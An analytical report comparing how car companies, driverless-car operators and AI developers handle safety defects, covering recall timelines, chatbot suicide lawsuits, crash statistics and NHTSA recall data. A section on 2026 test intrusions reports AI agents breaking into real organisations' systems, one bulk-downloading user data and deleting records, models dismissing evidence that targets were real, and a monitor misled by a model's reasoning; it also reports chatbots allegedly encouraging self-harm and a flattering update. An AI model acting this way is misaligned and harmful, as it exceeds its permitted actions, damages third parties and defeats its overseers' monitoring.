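The table applies the same five dates to each case. A dash means there is no established date.

| Case | First warning | Company aware | Defect decision | Remedy delivered | Remedy shown to work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla charging adapters | – | – | By January 2014 | Software by January 2014, new adapters later | – |
| GM pickup trucks | – | – | By January 2014 | As owners visited dealers | – |
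| Uber, Tempe | By March 13, 2018 (manager's email) | March 2018 | No recall; testing stopped within a day of the crash | By December 2018 | – |
| Cruise, San Francisco | October 2, 2023 | October 3, 2023 | By November 2, 2023 | Promised before driverless service resumed | – |
| Waymo, school buses | September 22, 2025 | October 2025 | December 2, 2025 | November 17, 2025 | In doubt; recall query opened November 2026 |
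| Waymo, freeway construction | April 11, 2026 | April 20, 2026 | June 8, 2026 | June 29, 2026 | No; similar incidents from October 2026 |
| Waymo, closed freeway lanes | October 1, 2026 | By November 6, 2026 | By November 19, 2026 | Final remedy pending | – |

The driverless-car operators decided within weeks or a few months, while GM took years over the ignition switch. Owning the fleet, being able to send software to the cars and needing a permit could each explain the difference. These cases don't show which of them did, because every operator had all three in some form.

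The cases also differ in severity. Uber's car killed someone and Cruise's seriously injured someone, whereas Waymo reported no collisions from the faults it recalled. Uber may have stopped at once because of the death, and Waymo might do the same if one of its cars killed someone. Waymo's fleet was also larger. Its recalls grew from 3,067 vehicles to 4,488 in under a year, while Cruise recalled 950 systems. A larger fleet encounters rare situations sooner and more often, which helps a company spot a defect but also makes a partial fix look worse.

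Regulation also differed between the cases. Arizona supervised Uber lightly in 2018, before the federal order on crash reports. Public attention was uneven too. Cruise counted 165 pieces of press coverage of its crash, and a video of the Waymo car trying to pass the police was widely shared, but most of the closed-lane incidents drew much less attention. Each company could also learn from the earlier cases. By the time its car hit the child in Santa Monica, Waymo had seen Cruise lose its permit after leaving the worst part of a crash out of its account. That may be as good an explanation for Waymo's prompt call to NHTSA as any difference in character.

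## AI developers: what lawsuits and company statements show

A company that runs a chatbot can change it for every user at once, much as Tesla can send software to its whole fleet. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that had made the chatbot too flattering, days after releasing it. But no American law sets a deadline for reporting a defect in a chatbot, specifies which users the company must notify, or gives a regulator a case file to reopen if the fix fails, as recall law does for cars.

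### Reporting duties and their gaps

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. Such incidents include a model escaping its developer's control and injuring someone, and harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law sets at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The definition does not obviously cover the death of one teenager after months of talking to a chatbot.

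A separate California law on companion chatbots requires operators to publish a procedure for dealing with users who express suicidal thoughts. From July 2027, operators must also report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. Those reports will give totals and will not describe individual deaths.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, including deaths, to the European Commission "without undue delay". The Commission can also ask a developer to withdraw a model. Developers do not have to publish these reports.

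The public evidence about AI developers comes mostly from lawsuits and the companies' own announcements. A carmaker's recall report contains a dated chronology, though it may be selective. In a lawsuit, the lawyers for the family and the company each choose which facts to present. Their accounts remain allegations until a judge or jury weighs them, and most of these cases have not reached that stage.

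### Character.AI: 13 months from lawsuit to ban

Character.AI lets people talk to invented characters, most of them created by other users. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide on February 28, 2024, after months of intense conversations with chatbots on the platform. That October, his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google.

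Garcia alleged in general terms that the company's founders had understood the dangers of humanlike chatbots since their time at Google, which had declined to release an earlier chatbot of theirs over safety concerns. She alleged that they offered the technology to children anyway.

Within a day of the lawsuit, Character.AI said it had recently added a pop-up that directed users to a suicide hotline when they typed certain phrases. It also promised to adjust its models for minors, remind users that the characters were not real and notify them after an hour of use. It introduced a separate model for under-18s in December 2024 and weekly activity summaries for parents in March 2025. It did not announce a ban on open-ended chats for minors until October 2025. The ban took full effect on November 25, 13 months after the lawsuit and almost 21 months after Sewell's death.

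Every measure before the ban let teenagers keep using the service, just as Tesla's Autopilot recall added warnings and left the feature in place. The ban ended teenagers' open-ended chats, the main attraction. It came after more families had sued and two weeks after California's governor signed the companion-chatbot law. The company cited news reports and questions from regulators, so Garcia's lawsuit does not fully explain the ban.

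Some evidence suggests that the early changes left serious gaps. Kentucky's attorney general has also sued Character.AI, and Oberoi (2026), in *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, described a newly unredacted version of the complaint. It contains conversations from 2025, some allegedly with children, in which chatbots encouraged users to starve or injure themselves. If authentic, these conversations took place after the company's first round of fixes. Oberoi could not reproduce the behaviour in October 2026, after further safety measures, but one reporter's attempts are weak evidence of how the chatbots behave across millions of private conversations.

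Character.AI argued in Garcia's case that the First Amendment's protection of free speech covered its chatbots' output. The judge rejected that argument and let most of the claims proceed, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). The ruling did not decide whether the chatbot had caused Sewell's death.

In January 2026 Garcia reached an agreement with all the defendants, who also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, KEYT reported. The court dismissed her suit and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). No court will decide the case unless it is reopened. The companies did not disclose the terms, and Fortune (2026) found no admission of liability in the filings. In the Georgia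 lawsuit against GM, the family's lawyer exposed the changed ignition switch before GM settled. The Character.AI settlements have produced no comparable public account of who knew what.

### What the bankruptcy shows about lawsuits

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, and blamed "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026). *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) says the company has found a buyer for the platform at just over $32 million, and that Disney has agreed to pay $20 million for a licence to some of the company's technology and certain other assets. The platform's buyer will not receive the accounts of users under 18. A court must still approve the sales and has scheduled a hearing for December 7 and 8.

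Lawsuits probably contributed to Character.AI's bankruptcy, but nobody can say how much. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) quotes a court filing in which the company cited its high costs first, then "potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". Investors had valued the company at more than $1 billion in March 2023, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. It had no revenue then, and its founders and dozens of employees left for Google in 2024.

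The threat of bankruptcy is also a weaker incentive than it seems. Google rehired Character.AI's founders in a deal worth $2.7 billion, and they had left the company before Garcia sued. The people who made the early design decisions were therefore no longer running the company when it failed. GM likewise went bankrupt after it made the ignition switch decisions but before most of the resulting costs.

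### OpenAI: warnings inside the chat history

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on April 11, 2025, after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on August 26. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged Adam's suicidal thoughts and helped him plan his death, according to Tech Justice Law Project's *From Homework Help to Suicide Planning* (2025), a press release from the family's side.

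The Raines' claim about what the company knew is much more specific than Garcia's. According to Fortune (2025), they allege that OpenAI's systems detected how serious the conversations were but did not end them, because the company put engagement ahead of safety. Center for Humane Technology's *Litigation Case Study* adds that self-harm flags on Adam's account increased tenfold and that ChatGPT mentioned suicide six times as often as he did. The center advised the family's lawyers, so these figures are part of the plaintiffs' case.

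If the figures are right, OpenAI's computers flagged the danger while there was still time to act. An automatic flag may never reach anyone responsible for safety, so this does not amount to awareness in the sense used for the car cases. But a company that builds a system to detect danger and sends its warnings to nobody has chosen not to become aware, and its ignorance should not excuse it much.

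OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. In its November 2025 reply, the company said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described risk factors, including recurring suicidal thoughts, dating from several years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). Malik's *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit* reports that OpenAI also argued that he had misused the product and that the company's liability was limited.

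The 100 referrals and the tenfold rise in flags can both be true, since both sides draw on the same long chat history. The earlier risk factors OpenAI cites matter to the question of cause. The referrals help OpenAI less, because if a user keeps returning to the subject after 100 suggestions to get help, the suggestions are not working. The misuse argument would be weak under recall law, because by 2025 it was easy to foresee that a distressed teenager would confide in a chatbot, particularly after Garcia's lawsuit.

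### What OpenAI changed

On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged in a blog post that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. It released parental controls on September 29, 2025, about five weeks after the lawsuit. The controls let parents link their accounts to a teenager's, set hours when ChatGPT was unavailable and receive an alert if the system detected signs of acute distress. In January 2026 OpenAI began estimating users' ages to apply stricter settings to those who seemed to be minors.

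| | Character.AI | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Death | February 28, 2024 | April 11, 2025 |
| Lawsuit | October 2024 | August 26, 2025 |
| First public response on safety | Within a day of the lawsuit | Day of the lawsuit |
| Tools for parents | March 2025 | September 29, 2025 |
| Strictest measure for minors | No open-ended chats from November 25, 2025 | Age estimates and stricter settings from January 2026 |
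| Litigation in early December 2026 | Five family cases settled; company in bankruptcy | 33 coordinated cases pending |

OpenAI was quicker than Character.AI to give parents some control, though it also had more warning. It released parental controls five weeks after the Raines sued, but that was 11 months after Garcia's lawsuit had made the danger public.

Both companies announced safety measures as soon as a family sued. Lawsuits therefore look like a strong incentive, but some of the measures must already have been in preparation, and a company has an obvious reason to announce them on a day of bad publicity. Without a chronology like the one in a recall report, it is hard to tell which measures the lawsuits prompted and which the companies had already planned.

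Users can also pressure a company to keep a product available. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o, the model at issue in the Raine case, from ChatGPT. Many users had grown attached to GPT-4o and protested, and OpenAI restored it for paying customers within days. OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026, saying that very few people still chose it. The company had little to lose by then, so the retirement is poor evidence of how it weighs safety against popularity.

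It is still uncertain whether the newer safeguards work. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that an updated model behaved as intended in 91 percent of difficult test conversations about self-harm and suicide, up from 77 percent for the previous version. OpenAI ran these tests itself, and they did not measure what happened to real users.

The death of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died by suicide in April 2026, raises doubts about the parental controls and age estimates that OpenAI had introduced months earlier. His father, Charbel, alleges that when Mathias expressed suicidal thoughts that March, ChatGPT neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). No court has tested the claim. Charbel Habib also said his family had not been worried about ChatGPT,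 and controls that parents have to set up will do little for families who see no danger.

### The cases against OpenAI

The Raine case is now part of a larger proceeding. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reported that a San Francisco judge agreed in February 2026 to coordinate 12 wrongful-death lawsuits and paused them until a trial judge was assigned. By December, 33 lawsuits were before Judge Ethan Schulman. Under coordination, one judge handles the shared questions before trial, which saves work but can keep an early case waiting for later ones.

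One question is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. The Raines rely partly on strict product liability. They argue that ChatGPT failed to perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). Under strict liability, a family has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the company was careless. OpenAI says ChatGPT is a service, to which strict product liability would not apply. The families could still sue for negligence, but they would have to show that OpenAI failed to take reasonable care.

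The standard of liability would affect how much companies want to know about their users. If liability depends on carelessness, every ignored warning in a company's files helps the plaintiffs, which gives the company a reason not to monitor users too closely. OpenAI has already used lack of knowledge as a defence in another case, brought by a woman over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. She alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged the gunman. OpenAI replied that it could not have known his plans and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Strict liability would weaken the incentive to stay ignorant, because not knowing about a defect would be less of a defence.

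Eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). The states used the same outside counsel, and their complaints share long identical passages. The lawsuits considerably increase the pressure on OpenAI, but they are closer to one set of allegations filed eight times than to eight separate inquiries.

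### Test intrusions at four developers

In the summer of 2026, several developers had to disclose the same kind of failure, which allows a fairer comparison. Developers test how well their models can hack by having them break into practice computers. In some of these tests, models got into the systems of real organisations, though nobody died.

In July, OpenAI disclosed that an AI agent it was testing had reached the internal systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, then reviewed its own tests, according to McKerchar in *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*. On July 30, Anthropic reported that it had found three incidents in 141,006 test runs. CNN reported in August that Meta had confirmed a similar case, and the Indian Express reported in September that Google had too.

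| Developer | Public disclosure | Real organisations entered |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July 2026 | Hugging Face |
| Anthropic | July 30, 2026, with a fourth incident in September | Three in the July report, others in the fourth incident |
| Meta | August 2026 | One company |
| Google | September 2026 | Three companies |

The order of the announcements suggests that one company's disclosure can prompt another to search for the same fault. In the car industry, NHTSA sometimes prompts such searches by asking rival manufacturers for their data. The order does not show which company was most candid. Google may have announced last because it held back the news or because it found its cases last, and we could tell which only by knowing when its staff first learned of them.

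Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) is an unusually full account that includes the company's own mistakes. In one incident, a model downloaded a company's user data in bulk and deleted records. Anthropic's first search missed some test records, and it found the fourth incident only in August, while gathering records for METR, an outside organisation it had asked to investigate. That incident happened in January, about eight months before the public heard of it. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million records and found no other case as serious. It said it had notified everyone affected.

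Anthropic also publicly withdrew part of its first explanation. In July it had described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models seemed to believe that everything they attacked was part of an exercise. Six weeks later it concluded that the models had tended to dismiss evidence that the targets were real, and had pursued their tasks recklessly. Anthropic had relied on the models' own stated reasoning, and wrote, "We should have avoided making such strong claims." It blamed the error partly on its wish to disclose quickly. Anthropic had misread its evidence, whereas Cruise's first report to NHTSA left out a fact that its staff already knew.

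Anthropic's remedy is incomplete. In a simulated version of the worst incident, the model responsible took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time. Anthropic warned that these results might not carry over to real systems. It has added monitors that would have blocked such behaviour, but one type would have missed the worst incident because the model's reasoning misled it.

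Developers that let a government test their models do not have sole control over what the public learns about those models. On August 4 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that an Anthropic model had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of its tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledged the case.

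Some observers suspected a marketing motive. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* quoted an analyst who joked that Anthropic was boasting of having beaten OpenAI by three break-ins to one. The suspicion has some merit, because a report that a model broke into real companies also advertises how capable it is, whereas no carmaker gains customers by announcing that its engines stall. But a company interested only in publicity probably would not have followed up with a long report on its model's recklessness.

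Disclosing the intrusions also had fairly minor consequences for the developers. California's law probably did not require them to report the intrusions, since nobody was injured, and no developer had to withdraw a popular product. OpenAI voluntarily disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion in the same year that it was denying responsibility in court for Adam Raine's death. The prospect of paying damages to dozens of families probably explains much of the difference between the two responses.

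## What one incident can and cannot show

It takes different evidence to show that a product caused a death, that it is more dangerous than its rivals, and that the company's response reveals its character. People tend to draw all three conclusions at once after a fatal accident. To establish the cause, investigators have to reconstruct one event. Showing that a product is unusually dangerous requires counting both the deaths and the miles or hours of use. Judging a company's character requires looking at many of its decisions, including those that turned out well and never made the news.

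### The crash in Katy, Texas

On the evening of June 19, 2026, a Tesla Model 3 ran off the end of a residential street in Katy, near Houston, and broke through the brick wall of a house at more than 70 miles per hour. It killed Martha Avila, 76, who was standing in her front room. The Straits Times reported in *US opens probe of fatal Tesla crash into Texas home* (2026) that the driver told the police he had been using driver assistance and that NHTSA was investigating. Four days after the crash, Avila's daughter and son-in-law sued Tesla and the driver, according to ABC13 Houston's *Crash victim's family files lawsuit against Tesla, driver* (2026).

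By then Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's work on self-driving, had posted online that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down. The NTSB confirmed this on July 15. According to its *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), data from the car showed the driver had engaged Full Self-Driving (Supervised) and then overridden it by pressing the pedal to 100 percent. The speed limit was 30 miles per hour.

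The early reports were accurate but incomplete. The self-driving system was on, but a driver can override its choice of speed by pressing the accelerator while it stays on. Readers who heard only that the system was on would naturally assume that it had driven the car into the house.

Some of the coverage in July went too far the other way. The NTSB was still working out the probable cause, but The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home* said the agency had found that the driver, not the software, caused the crash. David Shepardson of Reuters wrote, fairly, that the preliminary findings supported Tesla's argument. The pedal data show that the driver floored the accelerator, but not why. He may have mistaken it for the brake, fallen ill or meant to speed. Police had arrested him for manslaughter on July 1, and he had not yet entered a plea when ABC News' *Driver in deadly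 Tesla crash pressed accelerator to 100% before hitting house* (2026) appeared.

The design of the car may also have contributed. Tesla's obstacle-aware acceleration limits power when a driver presses the accelerator with something in the way. *A note on Tesla's revised safety report crash rates* (Goodall, 2024) lists it as working only up to 10 miles per hour in the 2023 software. It is reasonable to ask whether a car should also limit power when a driver floors the pedal at 30 miles per hour on a dead-end street. In the Benavides case, the driver had also overridden Autopilot with the accelerator, and the jury still held Tesla one-third responsible. Although the Katy data are strong evidence that the software did not set the car's speed to 70 miles per hour, they are much weaker evidence that no better design would have saved Avila.

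Investigators had already corrected an early account of another Texas crash. In April 2021 two men died when a Tesla Model S hit a tree near Spring, and local police believed nobody had been in the driver's seat. The NTSB then found home security footage of the owner getting into that seat, according to Claims Journal's *Automated Steering ‘Not Available’ on Texas Road Where Tesla Crashed* (2021). The NTSB's tests also showed that Autopilot's steering would not switch on at that spot. NTSB (2021) warned readers not to draw conclusions about the cause from a preliminary report. Almost two years later the board attributed the crash to the driver's speed and intoxication.

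### The wrong pedal

NHTSA has had to decide the same question, whether the car or the driver was responsible, for much larger numbers of Teslas. On December 4, 2026, it denied a petition for a recall over sudden acceleration. The petitioner wanted 2.2 million cars recalled, according to Claims Journal's *Recall of 2.2 Million Tesla Vehicles Over Acceleration Claims Rejected* (2026), but that figure doesn't show how many had failed. The agency examined 23 incidents, all in cars being driven manually, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *查了三年半 还是认为是驾驶员操作失误！美国驳回220万辆特斯拉召回申请* (2026).

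The petitioner theorized that a fault in the low-voltage electronics could make a car speed up with nobody touching the accelerator. Lee-Jones (2026), in *NHTSA Rejects Tesla Sudden Acceleration Recall Petition*, quoted the agency as finding "no basis to correlate the petitioner's hypothesis" with the reports. NHTSA thought the likely cause was driver error, such as pressing the accelerator instead of the brake. It took almost three and a half years to decide on the petition, although its target is four months.

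This was the third such petition that NHTSA had turned down.

| Decision | Claim | Cars covered | NHTSA's finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2021 | Cars accelerate without the driver's input | 662,000 | Drivers pressed the wrong pedal |
| March 2026 | The controls make it easier to press the wrong pedal | 2.26 million | Very few relevant incidents; cars responded as intended |
| December 2026 | An electronic fault makes cars accelerate | 2.2 million | No link between the theory and the incidents |

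Insurance Journal (2021) reported that the 2021 petition cited 232 complaints, including 203 crashes, and that NHTSA added 14 more complaints. Yet AP reported that in every case with available data, the evidence indicated that the driver had pressed the wrong pedal. If drivers occasionally make this mistake and sincerely believe they were braking, a large fleet will produce hundreds of such complaints even when nothing is wrong with the cars.

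The qualification "with data available" is important, and the data themselves have a limitation. A car's log records the signal from the pedal's sensors, so it would also record a false signal produced by an electronic fault. Carmakers guard against this by fitting two sensors whose readings have to agree, and investigators can compare the log with video or brake data. NHTSA's decisions are good evidence against an electronic fault in the incidents it reviewed, but they can't prove that no Tesla will ever have one.

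The March 2026 petition raised a different possibility, that the car's design leads drivers to press the wrong pedal. Many Teslas slow down automatically when the driver lifts off the accelerator, so drivers seldom use the brake and might reach for the wrong pedal in an emergency. Reuters reported that NHTSA found no evidence of a safety defect there either. The theory still deserved its own investigation, because proof that a driver pressed the wrong pedal would not have shown whether the design contributed to the mistake.

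### A driver convicted after a defect crash

Blaming a driver for a defect can do at least as much harm as the opposite mistake. In November 2004 Candice Anderson's Saturn Ion left a road in Texas and hit a tree, killing her fiancé, Gene Mikale Erickson. The airbags did not deploy. Police found traces of an anti-anxiety drug in her blood, and in 2007 she pleaded guilty to criminally negligent homicide. She had believed for ten years that she was to blame when a judge cleared her in November 2014, after GM acknowledged that the crash was linked to its ignition switch.

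Driver error is an easy explanation because every ordinary car has a driver, and most drivers have done something imperfect shortly before they crash. Evidence helps decide between rival explanations only if it would look different under each. Anderson would have had the drug in her blood whether or not the switch had slipped, so the test result could not show which had happened. The position of the key could have shown this, and two years later the same kind of evidence led a Wisconsin state trooper to the defect in the Cobalt.

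The pedal data from Katy are useful in the same way, because a car accelerating on the software's command would not normally record a fully pressed pedal. Investigators could learn much less from an Ion, because the defect could also stop its crash recorder from storing data.

### One death in 130 million miles

A product that clearly contributed to a death may still be safer than the alternatives. Tesla made this argument in June 2016, when it announced the death of Joshua Brown in Florida. Tesla wrote that this was the first known death in just over 130 million miles of driving on Autopilot, while the average for all vehicles in the United States was one death every 94 million miles. That is 0.77 deaths per 100 million miles for Autopilot, compared with 1.06 for all U.S. vehicles.

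The comparison looks favorable to Tesla, but it rests on a single event. Rare, independent events follow what statisticians call a Poisson distribution. If the expected number of deaths over some distance is λ, the chance of seeing none is e^(−λ), and the chance of seeing exactly one is λe^(−λ). The exact 95 percent interval for λ consists of the values that are reasonably compatible with the count. At the lower end, λ is so small that even one death would be surprising:

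1 − e^(−λ) = 0.025, which gives λ = 0.025

At the upper end, λ is so large that seeing only one death, or none, would be surprising:

e^(−λ)(1 + λ) = 0.025, which gives λ = 5.57

Tesla's figure was compatible with rates from about 0.02 to 4.3 deaths per 100 million miles, so Autopilot could have been anywhere from about 50 times safer than the average American vehicle to about four times as dangerous.

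One death more or less would have greatly changed the death rate implied by Tesla's 130 million miles. In January 2016, a young man named Gao Yaning died in Hebei, China, when his Tesla hit a road-sweeping truck. His family believed that Autopilot was on. Tesla said it could not tell because the car had been too badly damaged to send its data. The table shows the rate for different numbers of deaths.

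| Deaths counted | Deaths per 100 million miles | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (if Brown had survived) | 0 | 0 to 2.8 |
| 1 (Brown) | 0.77 | 0.02 to 4.3 |
| 2 (Brown and Gao) | 1.54 | 0.19 to 5.6 |

The national average of 1.06 lies well inside all three intervals, so none of these counts shows that Autopilot was safer or more dangerous than average, even though including Gao's death moves its estimated rate from below the average to above it. Critics who took Brown's death as proof that Autopilot was unusually dangerous had no better statistical evidence than Tesla did.

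Even a record with no deaths would have needed more miles to be conclusive. To be 95 percent confident that a system's death rate is below 1.06 per 100 million miles, its operator would need about 280 million miles without a death. Showing that the system is modestly safer than that rate, for example by a fifth, takes billions of miles.

### Why more miles are not enough

A bigger sample makes the estimate more precise, but it doesn't make the comparison fair. The average American death rate per mile includes motorcycles, 20-year-old pickup trucks, drunk teenagers and unlit country roads. In 2016 Teslas were new, expensive cars with good crash protection, and their owners used Autopilot mostly on freeways, which have far fewer deaths per mile than other roads.

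A hypothetical example shows how much road type can distort a comparison of crash rates. Suppose a driver-assistance system has no effect on safety, and that cars crash 20 times per 100 million miles on freeways and 80 times on other roads. If drivers do 95 percent of their assisted miles on freeways, the assisted rate is 23. If they do only 30 percent of their unassisted miles there, the unassisted rate is 62. The system would appear to prevent almost two-thirds of crashes even though it prevents none. Data from another ten billion miles would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

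*Normalizing crash risk of partially automated vehicles under sparse data* used Tesla's published figures to compare crash rates for Teslas using Autopilot and Teslas using only features such as automatic emergency braking. The rate was 43 percent lower with Autopilot, but only 10 percent lower after adjusting for freeway driving.

The choice of comparison group matters too. Tesla used to publish separate crash rates for cars driving without Autopilot, with and without their other safety features active. In January 2023 it merged the two groups and revised its past figures. Goodall found that the merged rate was suspiciously close to the rate for cars without the safety features. For early 2020, the new figure would make sense only if drivers had covered about six times as many miles without those features as with them. That is hard to believe, because emergency braking switches itself on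 at the start of every drive.

The revision made Autopilot look better. In Tesla's original figures for that quarter, cars with active safety features crashed about twice as often per mile as cars on Autopilot. In the revised figures, cars without Autopilot crashed about three times as often. Goodall considered several explanations, including missing data and different ways of classifying crashes, but could not settle on one. The figures do not show that Tesla meant to mislead anyone.

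Outsiders can't easily calculate a crash rate themselves, because NHTSA requires companies to report crashes but not the miles driven with the system on. Condon (2026), in *Runaway Tesla that crashed into a grandmother’s living room*, counted 46 special crash investigations of Tesla's driver assistance in a decade, more than a dozen of which involved at least one death. Reuters put the number of deaths at about two dozen, which is compatible because one crash can kill several people. Neither count accounts for miles driven. NHTSA also selects these crashes because it suspects that driver assistance was in use, and they include the Katy crash, although the driver had pressed the accelerator to the floor.

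A fair comparison would count crashes the same way with the system on and off, for the same models, on the same kinds of road, with similar drivers. Tesla probably has most of the data needed, but its answers to NHTSA about the Autopilot recall are confidential.

### Why famous delays mislead

One incident is least able to support conclusions about a company's character, though these are perhaps the conclusions people hold most confidently. The first problem is that slow responses are more likely to become known. The longer a company waits, the more people a dangerous defect is likely to kill, and more deaths make reporters, lawyers and Congress more likely to take an interest.

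Suppose a carmaker has 100 defects, each of which kills one person a year on average until the company recalls the cars. It issues recalls for 90 of them after six months and for the other 10 after six years. If the press reports a defect only after five deaths, about seven of the slow cases will become famous, and almost certainly none of the quick ones. Anyone who knew the company only from the news would think it normally took six years. A company with twice as many defects and the same response times would have twice as many scandals.

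The usual comparison of GM with Tesla sets GM's ignition switch defect against Tesla's battery fires of 2013. The switch is famous because GM was slow to act, and the fires largely because Tesla was quick. Nobody chose either case because it was typical of the company. GM took about as long to recall the Impala over its slipping ignition as it took with the Cobalt, but hardly anyone remembers the Impala delay, and GM knew of no deaths from that fault.

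Deaths also change how people judge a decision. In 1988, the psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Hershey asked people to rate decisions such as a surgeon's choice to operate. People rated the decision as worse when the patient died, even though everyone got the same information about the risks. This is called outcome bias, and the remedy is to judge a decision by what the person knew, or should have found out, when making it.

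GM's staff already knew enough about the stalling in 2005 to make turning down the improved key a bad decision, regardless of how many deaths were later counted. Judging companies by what they knew at the time is harsher on the lucky ones than judging them by outcomes. Waymo kept its cars on freeways last autumn through eight incidents in closed lanes, and the fact that nobody was hurt does not justify that choice.

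Missing evidence also distorts the comparison. The public knows about the "GM nod" because investigators went through the company's files. Nobody has published a comparable search of Tesla's files on Autopilot. If Tesla's managers seem less callous than GM's engineers in published accounts, that may be partly because outsiders have seen less of their internal email.

Crash reports have gaps as well. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) describes redacted federal records that list the company's systems as engaged. NHTSA's reporting order has let companies mark the crash description and software version as confidential, so the public may learn little more than that the system was on. That is not enough to establish the cause. The Katy crash would also count as a crash with driver assistance engaged, and without the pedal data a reader would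 probably blame the software.

In that case a Tesla executive published the pedal data within three days. He was right, and most companies would have done the same. But a company that can release data when they help it and redact descriptions when it prefers to will tend to look better than its full record justifies. Redaction can also hurt Tesla, since suspicious readers will guess at what was removed. Publishing a short factual account of every fatal crash, including the driver's use of the pedals, would address both problems.

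### What a single case can establish

One well-documented crash can prove that a car can fail in a particular way. The Wisconsin crash was enough to show, without a national death rate, that a slipping key could disable the airbags. Every car with the same switch and wiring was then suspect, and an engineer who took the trooper's report seriously would have known what to test. Testing could begin before anyone knew how often the key slipped. American defect law allows for this, since it does not require proof that a car is deadlier than its competitors.

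A single case can also refute a claim about all cases. The Autopilot recall shows that being able to send out software overnight doesn't guarantee a quick decision. GM recalled its pickup trucks within a year of putting them on sale, so it was not slow with every defect. Companies also sometimes stop without an order from a regulator, as Uber did when it halted its self-driving car tests after Elaine Herzberg's death.

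Most claims about companies describe what tends to happen, for example, that GM is usually slow or that lawsuits generally work better than fines. No single crash, however well investigated, can confirm or refute a claim like that.

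## Recall records across the industry

In the United States, every manufacturer files the same kind of recall report with NHTSA, so companies can be compared across all their recalls, not just the famous ones. The records are quite good evidence of how quickly owners get a repair, but weaker evidence of how long companies hesitate before issuing a recall.

### Influenced recalls are few but large

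In 2025 manufacturers filed 997 recalls covering 31.3 million vehicles, tires, child seats and other equipment, according to NHTSA's *2025 Annual Report Safety Recalls* (2026). The agency labelled 123 of these recalls "influenced", meaning they followed action by the agency. These made up 12 percent of the recalls but covered 15.8 million units, about half the total. The average influenced recall covered about 128,000 units, compared with about 18,000 for the others.

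Companies may be fixing small problems without prompting and resisting expensive recalls. But NHTSA has few investigators and good reason to assign them to the defects that affect the most vehicles, which would produce the same pattern even if companies were equally willing to recall everything.

The number of influenced recalls also changes too quickly to measure companies' attitudes. It was 33 in 2022 and 47 in 2024, then more than doubled in 2025, and carmakers surely did not become that much less willing to recall vehicles in one year. NHTSA's own activity varies a good deal. Damavandi and Astvansh's *Unveiling Regulatory Operations* covers the investigations that the agency opened or closed between January 2009 and May 2021, which involved 187 manufacturers. NHTSA opened 65 investigations in 2015, 28 in 2016 and only 12 in 2020. One investigation led to 111 separate recalls, so a single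 case can greatly change a year's count.

### How long owners wait for a repair

For vehicle recalls filed from 2021 to 2025, the wait between the recall report and the final remedy was as follows.

| Wait for a remedy | Share of recalls | Share of vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 2 months | 79% | 53% |
| 2 to 6 months | 15% | 26% |
| 6 to 12 months | 5% | 17% |
| More than a year | 1% | 4% |

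Most recalls come with a prompt remedy, but the remedy took longer than two months for almost half of the recalled vehicles. Large recalls have longer waits, probably because suppliers need time to make millions of parts.

NHTSA also averages the waits by manufacturer, but only for recalls in which the remedy took more than 60 days. It lists the slowest manufacturers among those with at least 75 recalls over the five years.

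| Manufacturer | Average wait in slow recalls (days) | Number of slow recalls |
|---|---|---|
| Nissan | 299 | 13 |
| Forest River | 228 | 6 |
| Fiat Chrysler (FCA) | 225 | 27 |
| Daimler Trucks | 208 | 42 |
| Ford | 174 | 110 |
| Volkswagen | 167 | 34 |
| BMW | 166 | 26 |
| General Motors | 153 | 38 |
| Kia | 153 | 17 |
| Mercedes-Benz | 131 | 30 |
| Hyundai | 126 | 24 |

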